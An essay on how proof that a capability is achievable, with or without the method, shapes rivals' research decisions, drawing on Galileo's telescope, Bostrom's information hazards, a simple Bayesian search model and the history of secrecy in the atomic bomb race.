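# What Rivals Learn from Proof That a Capability Is Achievable: Secrecy and Partial Disclosure in Technology Races

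## What a rival learns from proof that something can be done

A developer who proves that something can be done but withholds the method still gives rivals information. They learn that the goal is achievable, and they may get a hint of where to look for it. This problem arises in weapons programmes, in codebreaking, in the search for software flaws and among AI companies. Confirmation is credible news that someone has reached a capability, in a form that does not reveal the method (the design, procedure or know-how that achieves it). Partial disclosure means releasing some facts about a result while withholding others, usually the method.

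The telescope is an early case. Galileo Galilei describes how he came to build one in *Sidereus Nuncius*, the short 1610 book that announced his discovery of Jupiter's moons. In 1609, while teaching mathematics at Padua, he heard a rumour that a Dutchman had made a spyglass that made distant objects look close. Some people believed it and others denied it. A few days later Jacques Badovere, a French nobleman, confirmed it in a letter from Paris, and Galileo finally gave the problem his full attention. He fitted two spectacle lenses, one convex and one concave, into the ends of a lead tube, which made objects look three times closer. His best later instrument, on which he spared no labour or expense, made them look more than thirty times closer.

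In *The Assayer* (1623), Galileo writes that he heard a Fleming had presented Count Maurice of Nassau with a glass that showed distant things as distinctly as near ones. "That was all," he adds, but he could infer a lot from it. The word "glass" pointed to lenses, which any spectacle shop sold, and the effect showed what the lenses had to do. Since someone had presented the glass to a count, it was finished and small enough to carry. *The enduring legacy of a starry messenger*, in the Irish Times, quotes a 1609 letter to his brother-in-law which, if genuine, adds that the Flemish glass showed a man distinctly at two miles. A Dutch telescope was also in Padua itself by 1 August 1609, and historians still argue over whether Galileo or his friends saw one before he built his own.

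Galileo wrote that news of the Dutch telescope gave him the will to think about the problem, and that without it he might never have done so. Some would say that he could never have found the answer without being sure there was one, but he thought the news had helped him only by making him try. By his account, the Dutch maker had stumbled on the effect while handling lenses, whereas he had reasoned his way to it. A single lens could not work, because a concave one shrinks things, a convex one enlarges but blurs them, and glass with parallel faces does nothing. So he needed two, and since flat glass would add nothing to either of the others, they had to be a convex lens and a concave one.

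The argument is weaker than he claims. Elimination works only if the answer is among the candidates, and he knew to look among lenses only because of the news. (He also omits the pairing of two convex lenses, which makes a telescope with an inverted image.) Still, once he was considering lenses, the last trial took almost no effort, so being certain of success saved him little at that point. It would have saved him much more if each trial had required a year and a factory.

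Galileo also had a good reply. He dared his critics to rebuild the flying dove of Archytas, or the mirror with which Archimedes lit fires at a distance, since believing that someone had once made these things would not get them far. But these were ancient stories with no living witnesses, and by his own account of 1610, Galileo had not thrown himself into the work on the strength of a story either, but after Badovere's letter. Albert Van Helden, who translated *Sidereus Nuncius*, notes that the optical theory of the day could not have given Galileo much guidance, and that shop lenses could magnify no more than threefold. Galileo raised the magnification from three to thirty in his own workshop.

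### The steps between silence and publication

A rival can learn two secrets about a capability, that it is achievable and how to achieve it. The American strategist Bernard Brodie saw a wide gap between them. In *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons*, he wrote that a rival who knows that a weapon exists and roughly what it does will learn little more of value until he gets blueprints, detailed photographs, an account of the research difficulties or an actual model.

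Some technologies are easier than others to work out from the news that they exist. The telescope needed only two lenses and a tube, so learning that it worked was nearly enough to learn how to build one. According to Google Arts & Culture's *A mass of innumerable stars*, the Dutch authorities refused a patent on it because they thought nobody could keep its construction secret for very long. Another spectacle-maker in Middelburg was already saying that he knew how to build one.

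A developer can also stop part of the way. Six steps lead from silence to full publication, and the telescope's early history illustrates them:

| Step | What a rival learns | The telescope |
|---|---|---|
| Rumour | Somebody may have done it | Talk of a Dutch spyglass, which some believed and others denied |
| Announcement | A known party says it has done it | The presentation to Count Maurice |
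| Verified claim | A source the rival trusts vouches for it | Badovere's letter |
| Performance figures | How well it works, and so what to aim for | A man visible at two miles |
| Outline of the approach | What sort of solution it is | A tube with a convex and a concave lens |
| Method | How to make one that performs as well | How to grind lenses for thirtyfold magnification |

Confirmation begins at the stage where the news becomes credible, usually the verified claim. The stages do not always come in order, and performance figures often arrive with the rumour, as the two-mile figure seems to have done. Galileo published the outline but withheld the method. He described the tube and the shape of the lenses, gave the magnifications, and warned that anyone whose instrument magnified less than twentyfold would not see what he had seen, but he did not explain how to grind such lenses. He promised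 a complete theory of the instrument and never published one.

### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) calls this kind of danger an "information hazard", which he defines in *Information Hazards* as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, although a false report of success can also prompt real work. Of the many types he lists, three matter most for races.

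An idea hazard is the risk from a general idea, even without detailed specifications. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. He also includes demonstrations, because merely showing that a thing is possible sometimes makes it more likely that someone will try to copy it and succeed. He classes blueprints and gene sequences separately, as data hazards.

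An attention hazard can arise even when the idea is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many possible methods, and the hard part may be choosing one. If a country's public discussion of defence dwells on viral attacks, an enemy may conclude that viruses are a more promising weapon than chemicals or conventional explosives. Clumsy secrecy can have the same effect, because an adversary who notices the effort to hide an idea may infer that it is worth having.

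A signalling hazard comes from what an action reveals about the person who takes it. In Bostrom's example, serious scholars may avoid a subject that attracts cranks, for fear of looking like cranks themselves. In a race, an action more often reveals what someone knows. After the Second World War, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to decide how to respond to popular articles with titles like "How to Make an Atom Bomb", by physicists who had never worked on one. The historian of science Steven Shapin explains in *Loose Talk* (2021) that censoring an article confirmed that it contained genuine secrets, while approving one seemed to confirm its contents, so the commission settled on "no comment".

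Bostrom set out to list the ways true information can hurt people, but he says he has not tried to work out how common or serious they are.

### Who gains and who pays

People disclose what they can do because they benefit from it. Galileo presented his telescope to the Doge of Venice and got his professorship for life at double the salary. A company that announces a breakthrough may win customers, and a state that parades a new bomber hopes to be safer. But much of the harm from disclosure falls on people who had no part in the decision, and whoever made it does not bear their losses. Economists call such an effect an externality.

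Some invented numbers show how this goes wrong. Suppose an announcement brings a firm 10 in new business, loses it 4 because rivals catch up sooner, and does 20 in harm to outsiders because a dangerous technology arrives earlier and in more hands. The firm comes out 6 ahead, so it announces, but leaving aside what the rivals gain, everyone together is 14 worse off. Only the 20 is an externality. The firm bears the loss of 4 itself, which gives a developer in the lead a private reason to keep quiet. A developer far behind, or a researcher outside the race, doesn't have even that reason.

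In a technology race, two or more parties pursue the same capability, and each one's reward depends on achieving it before the others, or at least not long after them. News of one party's progress therefore changes how much the others think is worth spending. The race speeds up if existing competitors spend more, and it widens if new ones join.

Developing weapons faster can go badly even for the leader. Bostrom imagines that weapons come in generations and that no country can keep secret much more than one generation beyond its enemy's level. A leader that introduces new generations more quickly then gains no ground, because both sides advance faster, perhaps to a level at which wars become more destructive. Most of the people who would suffer in such a war have no say in how fast the weapons are developed.

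Openness does not always speed rivals up, though. Brodie recounts that for most of the nineteenth century, governments made little effort to hide new weapons. The London weekly *Engineering* printed cross-sections of the latest guns and engines. The German arms maker Krupp invited foreign artillery experts to its testing ground, and within three years after it introduced new armour in 1895, all the world's navies were putting that armour on new ships. A follower could therefore wait without falling far behind. Grand Admiral von Tirpitz, who ran the German navy, opposed building submarines partly because he thought richer states should pay for the experiments. At one point six other powers had some two hundred submarines between them while Germany had none. But Tirpitz was counting on getting the method. A rival that learns only that something can be done cannot avoid the expense of experiments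 by waiting, because it still has to find the method itself.

### The saying about the bomb

The best-known claim about confirmation is that the atomic bomb's most valuable secret was that it was possible. The claim seems to have no single author. The armed services had long held that the only way to keep a device secret is to keep its existence secret, and people applied this idea to the bomb very early. In the autumn of 1945 the University of Chicago Magazine reported that some scientists on the project had favoured never dropping the bomb, even as an experiment, because other countries might then assume that the project had failed and not try to build one. The practical objections were that the secret would get out and that somebody would have to account for two billion dollars.

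Other physicists denied that there was much of a secret. According to Time's *World War III Preview*, Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe thought that almost any industrial nation could start producing bombs in about five years without stealing anything. Brodie objected that the scientists who said "no secret" meant that the Soviet Union would get the bomb sooner or later, and that the difference between sooner and later could matter a great deal politically.

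The saying, in nearly its familiar form, comes from two writers of the early 1950s. One is the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whose *The Human Use of Human Beings* appeared in 1950 and in a revised edition in 1954. In the chapter *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, Wiener writes that the possibility of building the bomb was the one secret America might have kept. He reasons from codebreaking, where the most important thing to know is that the message is not gibberish. For this reason, people who send ciphers sometimes mix in meaningless ones. Scientists studying nature face the same difficulty, and one who knows that a problem has an answer, Wiener says, is already "some fifty per cent of his way" to it. That number is a figure of speech, and he offers no evidence for it.

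The other is Brodie, writing in the journal *World Politics* in 1953. He calls the bomb's existence the most important single secret about it, but he means something narrower than Wiener does. He thinks the news of Hiroshima made the Soviet government badly want a bomb and ensured that one could never wholly surprise it. He also thinks, as Galileo would have, that the news did not make a bomb much easier to build, and that secrecy could still delay the first Soviet one.

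Shapin repeats the saying in a modern form and also describes competing views of what "the secret" was. After the war, some Americans thought it lay in facts and drawings, some in the unwritten skill of people and factories, and others cared less about secrets than about controlling the uranium. Winston Churchill told the House of Commons in November 1945 that the practical production methods were what needed protecting. Anyone who calls possibility the most valuable secret ranks it above all of these and assumes that the news that a bomb was possible changed what rivals did. But Brodie himself notes that the Soviet government had learned of the bomb through its own channels before Hiroshima.

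## How confirmation changes whether and where a rival searches

When a rival learns that something can be done, how much it should change its plans depends on how likely it already thought that was, what the search costs, and what success is worth. A small model combines these factors. Its numbers are invented, but its parts come from economists' models of research races.

### When a search is worth its cost

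A project is feasible with probability p. If it is feasible, a searcher succeeds at a rate of L per year, so the chance of success in any short period is L times the length of that period, however long the search has already lasted. If the project isn't feasible, the search never succeeds. Searching costs c per year. Success pays V once and ends the search.

At any moment, then, searching brings in p × L × V a year on average and costs c, so it is worthwhile only while p, the probability of feasibility, is above c/(LV). This is the give-up threshold. A searcher whose p has fallen below it gains nothing by carrying on in the hope of better odds, because its own search can only lower p until it succeeds. Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, assume the same condition at the start of their two-firm race, where the probability of feasibility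 times the success rate times the total reward must exceed the running cost.

Let L be 0.25, so that a feasible project takes four years on average, and let c be 1 and V be 20. The threshold is then 1/(0.25 × 20), or 0.2.

A rival that puts p at 0.1 expects to earn 0.5 a year by searching and to spend 1, so it never starts. If it then learns for certain that someone else has succeeded, p rises to 1. The project itself is the same, but the rival now expects to spend c/L, which is 4, and to collect 20, so it values the project at 16.

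A rival that puts p at 0.5 does start, and every year without success is evidence against it. Statisticians call the probability before a piece of evidence the prior and the probability after it the posterior, and Bayes' rule gives the step from one to the other. A feasible project will still be unsolved after t years with probability e^(−Lt), where e is about 2.718, while an infeasible one will certainly be unsolved. So after t years of failure the probability of feasibility is

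p × e^(−Lt) / (p × e^(−Lt) + 1 − p).

The rival's estimate p that the project is feasible falls from 0.5 to 0.44 after one year without success, 0.38 after two and 0.27 after four. After about 5.5 years, the odds reach the threshold of one to four and the rival quits. A feasible project has a one in four chance of still being unsolved by then, so the rival can reason correctly and still abandon it, because it can't tell bad luck from an impossible task. Confirmation prevents this by setting p to 1, after which no run of bad luck can lower it.

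Firms grow pessimistic in the same way in richer models. In Malueg and Tsutsui's *Dynamic Research-and-Development Competition with Learning* (1997), firms choose how much to invest. They spend less and less as time passes without success, and may leave the race.

The same arithmetic works for other priors:

| Prior | Without the news | Chance of missing a feasible result | What confirmation adds if it comes at the start |
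|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Never starts | 100% | 16 |
| 0.3 | Quits after 2.2 years | 58% | 9.3 |
| 0.5 | Quits after 5.5 years | 25% | 4 |
| 0.9 | Quits after 14.3 years | 3% | 0.4 |

The last column is the chance of missing the result multiplied by 16, because a feasible project is still worth 16 when the rival abandons it. The news is worth most to the sceptic, because an enthusiast would very probably have reached the result anyway.

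A sceptical rival that sees a 0.1 chance that the capability is achievable thinks the answer will almost certainly be no. A truthful yes or no therefore has an expected value of only 1.6 to that rival, compared with 4.8 to a rival that sees a 0.5 chance. So the rivals whose plans would change most after confirmation may well not be looking for it.

A credible rumour can be enough to start a sceptical rival searching. If the rival puts the probability that the project is feasible at 0.1, its odds must rise from 1:9 to 1:4 to reach the threshold of 0.2. Any report more than 2.25 times as likely to circulate if the project is feasible as if it isn't will raise them past that point. A report nine times as likely raises the probability to 0.5, which is enough for five and a half years of work. Confirmation therefore matters more for keeping a search going than for starting one.

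Bare confirmation makes the search worth starting and worth finishing, although it leaves L unchanged and so doesn't make the search quicker. Galileo thought the news of the Dutch telescope had motivated him in more or less this way.

### From "something works" to "this works"

In practice, a rival usually has several methods to try. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that nothing works, and splits the other 10% among three methods, giving 5% to A, 3% to B and 2% to C. Confirmation rules out the possibility that nothing works, so the probability of each method rises tenfold, to 50%, 30% and 20%.

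Then the leader lets slip a detail, perhaps the size of the building or the name of a supplier. The rival estimates that the probability of seeing this detail is 0.1 if the leader used A, 0.8 if it used B and 0.4 if it used C. It multiplies each method's prior probability by the corresponding estimate, which gives 0.05, 0.24 and 0.08, and divides each result by their total, 0.37.

| | Nothing works | A | B | C |
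|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any news | 90% | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| After confirmation | 0% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| After the detail | 0% | 13.5% | 65% | 21.5% |

Confirmation alone did not change the order of the methods. A is still favoured over B by five to three, but it is now worth trying. If each method needs its own search, with the rate, cost and prize as before, then before the news none of the three was close to the 0.2 probability needed to justify a search.

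The detail does change the order, and the effect depends on which method is right. Without it, the rival would work on A alone for two years, until B looked equally good, and then divide its effort between them. If B is right, the detail cuts the average search from 12.7 years to 6.2. If A is right, the detail misdirects the rival even though it is accurate, and the average search grows from 8 years to 20. That possibility might comfort a leader who cannot stop a detail from getting out, although the detail still helps the rival when judged by the rival's own probabilities.

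Even a rival that is certain a capability is achievable may not search for it when the list of candidate methods is long. With six equally likely methods, finding the right one takes 24 years on average and so costs 24, which is more than the prize of 20. If a hint then rules out three of the methods, the average cost drops to 12 and the search becomes worthwhile. In fields like this, bare confirmation does very little harm compared with the hint. However, a hint can never save a rival more than the cost of trying everything on its list, and someone with a box of spectacle lenses could do that in an afternoon.

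Bostrom's attention hazard fits the same arithmetic. The dangerous idea was already on the list, and somebody's remark moved it to the top.

The 2026 disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture shows how confirmation could redirect a search without revealing the method. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing sets of points with more such pairs than the conjecture allows, using number fields, which are number systems that extend the ordinary fractions. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) write in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that the idea of getting counterexamples from number fields was not altogether new, but that perhaps most experts believed the conjecture. Someone who believes a conjecture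 has little reason to spend months trying to disprove it. News that a counterexample existed would have led those experts to look for one, but it would not have told them to use an endless tower of ever larger number fields, which was the new ingredient. How far they would have got with the news alone is unknown, since Alon and his colleagues were working from the proof.

### When the leader has taken the prize

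So far we have assumed that the follower collects the full 20. But the first to reach the goal may already have taken most of its value. Journals have little reason to publish a second proof of the same theorem, and a customer who has signed a long contract with the first supplier may not need another.

Even a follower that is certain of success must spend 4 on average to achieve it. If the prize the leader has left is worth less than 4, a fifth of V, the follower stays out no matter how sure it is that the capability is achievable. The threshold formula gives the same result, because replacing V with a remaining prize below 4 raises c/(LV) above 1, and no probability can be that high.

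The rival with a prior of 0.5, which is above that line, valued its search at about 3.2 before the news, allowing for the chance of searching for five and a half years and finding nothing. The news raises that value to 6 if the leader has left a prize of 10, but lowers it to 2 if the leader has left a prize of 6. Even in the second case, the rival will search for longer than it would have without the news, because it no longer has any reason to quit. Whether competitors welcome an announcement is therefore not a reliable guide to whether it will speed up a race.

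The sceptic had nothing to lose in the first place, and any prize above 4 brings it in.

Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, described this ambivalence for firms that do not know how hard a project is. When a rival completes an intermediate stage, a firm's chance of winning drops because the gap has widened. But the rival's success may also be a sign that the project is easier than the firm feared, or in Choi's words, "If you can do that, why not me?" Earlier models had only the first effect, so in them a rival's progress was always bad news. (Choi's firms cannot hide a success, and models in which the leader chooses what to reveal can come out differently.)

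Confirmation may also increase the value of the prize, because a state may want a new weapon more once its enemy has one. The state's threshold then falls at the same time as its p rises.

### What the simple model leaves out

The rival in the model learns only from its own failures and one announcement, but in a real race it also learns from other people's failures. If both firms in Song and Zhao's race would disclose a success at once, each treats the other's silence as a second failed search, and its belief falls twice as fast. With the numbers used here, two equal searchers who start with a belief of 0.5 would both give up after 2.8 years instead of 5.5. If firms can hide their successes, silence is weaker evidence of failure, and firms become discouraged more slowly.

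A searcher who can learn from others' results also has a reason to let them search first. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, study players who divide their time between a safe activity and a risky one whose quality is unknown. In one of their examples, several oil companies are near an unexplored site. Each would like another company to pay for the first wells, and once any company strikes oil, all of them drill. The result is too little exploration. In the symmetric version of the game, adding players does not increase the total amount of searching before everyone gives up. The expectation of learning from someone else's success is part of what holds each player back.

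For a player who looks only at the next moment, the threshold in Keller and colleagues matches the one above, which is the safe income the player gives up divided by the income from a good project. A more patient player keeps going somewhat below that threshold, because one success in Keller and colleagues' game opens up a series of later ones, which makes it worth giving up more safe income to learn whether the project is good. The threshold here would also be lower if the capability kept producing income after the first success.

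Dosis and Muthoo (2019), in *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition*, find that competition in a two-stage race can lead firms to experiment too much when the product is of fairly low value and to stop too early when it is of high value. So an announcement that draws in more rivals may not always bring the result sooner.

Two other simplifications matter more for judging real cases. First, in Keller and colleagues' game, as in the small model, the risky project is good for everybody or for nobody. A real leader's success proves only that the leader could do it with its own staff, factories and money, and a rival without them may reasonably keep its p below 1. Second, L is a fixed number that the rival knows. In practice, news of a success usually comes with some idea of how long the leader took and what it spent. Word that a rich competitor succeeded after twenty years confirms that the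 goal is feasible but also suggests a low L, which may discourage the rival more than the confirmation encourages it.

### Dantzig's homework

People who believe that a problem has an answer may also work on it differently, which no fixed L can capture. The usual example is George Dantzig, who later invented linear programming. In 1939 he was a new doctoral student of the statistician Jerzy Neyman at Berkeley. In *An Interview with George B. Dantzig* (Albers and Reid, 1986), he recalls arriving late to one of Neyman's classes and copying down two famous unsolved statistics problems from the blackboard, thinking they were homework. They seemed a little harder than usual, and he apologised for taking so long when he handed in his answers a few days later. About six weeks after that, Neyman came to his door with an introduction he had written for one of the solutions so that he could send it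 off for publication. *George B. Dantzig* (Cottle, 2024), a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, also says that Dantzig arrived late and mistook the problems for homework.

A minister who met Dantzig on an aeroplane put the story into a book on positive thinking. According to Dantzig, the moral was that he would have become discouraged and never solved the problems if he had known what they were.

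That may be so, but the story is weaker evidence for the power of confirmation than it looks. Nobody had solved these problems, so Dantzig's belief was false when he formed it. He also believed more than that the problems could be solved. A student who mistakes a problem for homework assumes that someone in the class can finish it within days using what the course has taught, so he has a high L and a short list of methods as well as a high p. Dantzig was also not a typical student. By his own estimate, his father had given him more than ten thousand geometry problems while he was at school.

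The later history of Dantzig's second problem weakens the sermon's lesson. Around 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald was about to publish a paper when someone pointed out that its main result was already in Dantzig's thesis. Wald had rediscovered the result independently, meaning that he found it without receiving the method from Dantzig. Nor had anyone assigned him the problem as homework, which would have implied that it could be solved. People are also more likely to retell a success like Dantzig's than the story of a student who spent a term on an exercise with a misprint in it.

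### Experiments on knowing that a problem is solvable

Psychologists have tested part of this under better conditions. In *Giving up problem solving*, Payne and Duggan (2011) gave people water-jar problems, which involve measuring out a given quantity by pouring between jars of fixed sizes. They told people accurately how likely a problem was to be solvable, then gave them unsolvable ones. Across three experiments, people who thought a solution was more likely kept trying longer. People also spent longer on problems with more possible positions. Payne and Duggan conclude that people decide when to give up by weighing the chance of success against the effort required, which is roughly what the rival in the model does. Because these problems had no solution, the experiments could not show whether trying longer leads to more success.

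*Initial judgment of solvability* (2023) describes two experiments in which half the problems were solvable, but different groups were told that a third, half or two-thirds were. In the first, 95 students looked at visual puzzles for up to four seconds each, judged whether each was solvable, and later tried them all with no time limit. Those who expected more solvable puzzles called more of them solvable, but were no better at telling which ones were. Students later spent more time on puzzles they had judged solvable, but only when those puzzles had no solution. In the second experiment, 90 students looked for a word that would pair with each of three others. Their expectations again affected their first impressions, if less clearly, but those impressions did not predict how long they worked. So telling people that success is likely does make them more optimistic, but it is less certain that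 it makes them work harder on the problems they could solve.

People also persist longer than the rival in the model. In the five experiments of *Conditions under which college students cease learning*, most students kept attempting unsolvable problems when they were free to stop. Ackerman (2026), in *Its Time to Opt Out*, calls it a robust finding that people spend the largest share of their time on the items they are least likely to get right. If searchers persist below the threshold, confirmation prevents fewer premature exits, and the table above overstates its value. But a finance ministry deciding whether to pay for another year of factories has more to lose than a student who wastes a few minutes, so it will probably behave more like the rival in the model.

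There is also some evidence that people persist less when they expect to be given the answer. In *On the prospect of knowing*, Risko, Huh and colleagues (2017) gave students anagrams with several solutions each and told some of them that they would receive the answers after giving up. A rival that expects the leader to publish soon is in a similar position and may sensibly put its money elsewhere.

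The closest thing to a test on research problems is *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026), which gave seven AI agents built on language models 40 mathematics problems that had been open at the start of 2026 but had since been solved. Without web access, no agent found proofs for more than seven of them. With access, the best agent found proofs for 27, nearly always after fetching the published solution. The best result was therefore much higher when agents could look up the method than when a solution merely existed. The problems were within AI's reach, since the published solutions to half of the 110 solved problems in the full benchmark credit an AI system with the key mathematics.

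The agents also tended to give up on hard problems with time to spare, which confirmation that a proof exists should prevent. But Yao and colleagues varied what the agents could look up, not what they believed about whether a proof existed. Telling half of them that one did would be an easy experiment, and it would replace Wiener's figure of fifty per cent with a measured one.

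## The fission bomb: secrecy, silence and the news of Hiroshima

The race for the atomic bomb comes fairly close to such an experiment, which nobody can run on a weapons programme. Five powers looked into building a bomb during the Second World War, all starting from the same published physics. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each split releases enough new neutrons to split further nuclei, it starts a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or an explosion. In early 1939 nobody knew whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction.

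### Szilard's campaign for silence

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew about fission. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries show dangerous results only to one another. Leading British physicists thought his reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. After trying various elements without success, he gave up in December 1938, much like the searcher in the model whose p has fallen below the threshold, and wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later he heard about fission and cancelled the letter.

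Szilard, now in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep quiet if they found that fission released neutrons. He began with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" According to Szilard's reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when pressed, put it at 10 per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if we may die of it. With the numbers used earlier, a stake five times larger lowers the give-up threshold from 0.2 to 0.04, which supports Rabi's point.

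On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the French work in Paris. He warned that physicists might have to withhold results, and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Weeks passed without a cable. Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie two days after Szilard did, and mentioned that he was studying fission but said nothing about secrecy. The French concluded that Szilard had dropped the idea and that they had a competitor. In March they announced in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

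Two groups at Columbia, Szilard's and Fermi's, had just found the same thing. Szilard and Walter Zinn had needed only an afternoon once they had rented a gram of radium. Both groups had sent papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, and asked it to delay them. When Fermi heard about the French note, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard thought the French would have to agree to secrecy if the Americans kept withholding their papers, because the Americans would see French results without revealing their own. George Pegram, the head of the department, eventually decided to publish, partly because of a misunderstanding. Rabi had discovered that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, knew about the Columbia experiments, and concluded that the news was out. But Goldhaber had heard about them from Szilard, who had sworn him to secrecy.

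While Pegram was making up his mind, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a better plan. Physicists would still send their papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Leading British physicists and a group in Washington promised their support. Niels Bohr agreed, although he doubted that a fission bomb would work and that anyone could hide the important results.

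Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in open science, and he and his colleagues could hardly believe that everyone would keep a pact proposed by two refugees. If somebody else published first, they would lose priority and might also lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also saw little danger in publishing, because they thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. They were picturing a bomb made with tons of natural uranium, and they were right about that kind of bomb.

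In April the French published a measurement showing that fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction. By the end of that month, German officials had met secretly to discuss fission and the war office had begun a secret project, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022). A pact probably would not have prevented this. Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had all thought of a uranium chain reaction within about a week of each other. According to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of reactions to the discovery, it was common knowledge in 1939 that a bomb had come closer.

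### The censorship of 1940 and a calculation in Birmingham

Physicists accepted secrecy after the war began, and by mid-1940 they were censoring themselves fairly thoroughly. Szilard persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement on graphite. He also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper suggesting that reactors could make a new element, later called plutonium, that would fission as readily as the best uranium.

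In June 1940 the *Physical Review* still printed one important paper, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson's report of their discovery of element 93, which decays into plutonium. Other physicists protested. Ord thinks the countries that could have used the paper did not notice it at the time, but Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) write in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* that German physicists read it that same month. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had been considering element 93 as an explosive, and he learned from the paper that he should consider element 94 instead. But Germany did not act on this. When the German army reviewed its uranium project in February 1942, the introduction and conclusion of its report praised element 94, but the technical chapters, which drew on 140 secret reports, recorded no work on it.

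Popp and colleagues think Germany lacked a sound reason to believe a bomb was practical. Britain got one in early 1940 from two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls. The year before, Francis Perrin in Paris had estimated that a bomb would need 44 tons of uranium, or 13 tons inside a shell that reflected neutrons. Frisch and Peierls considered nearly pure uranium-235, the light form that makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, and a reaction carried by fast neutrons. After a few days' work they concluded that a pound or two would be enough. Their estimate was much too low (the Hiroshima bomb held 64 kilograms of enriched uranium), but it meant that an aeroplane could carry an atomic bomb.

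Their memorandum led the British government to set up the MAUD committee, whose report of July 1941 helped persuade the Americans. The committee estimated that a plant able to make ten bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American uranium plants eventually cost more than forty times as much. The Allies committed themselves based on a calculation and a cost estimate that was far too low, without any confirmation that a bomb was achievable.

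### The graphite measurements

A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Slower neutrons are more likely to split uranium. The main candidates were heavy water, which was scarce, and graphite, which had to be extremely pure. In April 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption at 3.0 millibarns, which was encouragingly low, and kept the result secret. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured it at 7.5, give or take 1. A German theorist had calculated that a reactor could not work if the figure was above 7.8, so Bothe judged graphite unsuitable, and Germany concentrated on heavy water from a plant in occupied Norway.

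In the familiar account, Bothe mismeasured graphite and American secrecy kept him from discovering the error. Ord accepts that Bothe made the error and calls graphite a surprisingly important stumbling block, because someone with a wrong measurement has little reason to repeat it. If Ord is right, withholding a single measurement helped keep Germany from using graphite, the easier option, for the rest of the war.

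Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject this account. They reworked the wartime data with modern values and found that both sides had used the same wrong figure for how carbon scatters neutrons. With that corrected, the Siemens graphite Bothe tested has an absorption cross section of 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 to 5.5 for the graphites Fermi tested in 1942. The difference came mostly from boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Bothe had burned some of his graphite and measured the ash to subtract the effect of impurities, but much of the boron escaped during the burning, so he attributed its absorption to the carbon. Fermi had run into the same puzzle of missing boron two weeks earlier. Although Bothe was wrong about carbon itself, his result was correct for the best graphite that German industry made in quantity.

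The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too. In early 1941 Szilard thought heavy water or beryllium looked more promising. The following winter, two physicists visited a small firm in Pennsylvania that had been making graphite from an unusually pure petroleum coke. In May 1942 a test pile built with this graphite came within half a per cent of what a chain reaction needs, and the government took over the production of the country's largest graphite manufacturer to get more. Germany had imported American petroleum coke until January 1940. German manufacturers then turned increasingly to coke made from coal, and even the country's steelworks were short of coke.

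If Fermi had published his measurement for graphite, Bothe would have had good reason to suspect impurities. But Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen found the boron without it in April 1941, and the army accepted his finding in its review the next year and concluded that purer carbon was practically impossible to produce. Soviet physicists had already published a favourable verdict on graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940. Popp and colleagues also think that Germany was right to choose heavy water.

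Park and colleagues have the stronger argument, despite one piece of contrary evidence. In 1947 a Siemens manager told Werner Heisenberg, the scientific leader of the German project, that the firm could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940. If the Germans had been certain that graphite worked, they might have asked for it. But Fermi's first reactor took some 350 tons. An American success with graphite would have proved only that graphite could work for a country with American coke.

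### What Flerov read in the silence

The censorship also provided evidence of a bomb project. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, then serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals for reactions to a discovery he and Konstantin Petrzhak announced in the *Physical Review* in 1940. He found none, and noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so. (Ord dates the Soviet inference to 1940, but 1942 is the usual date.) Wellerstein (2013), in *Narratives of Manhattan Project secrecy*, adds that a group of Indian physicists also worked it out just by paying attention.

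Flerov's inference was a good one, because it is hard to think of an innocent reason for so many laboratories to stop publishing on the most exciting subject in physics at the same time. But he could infer from the silence only that the Americans were trying to build a bomb. The journals would have been just as empty if the project had been failing, so the silence was much weaker evidence that a bomb could be built than confirmation of a success would have been.

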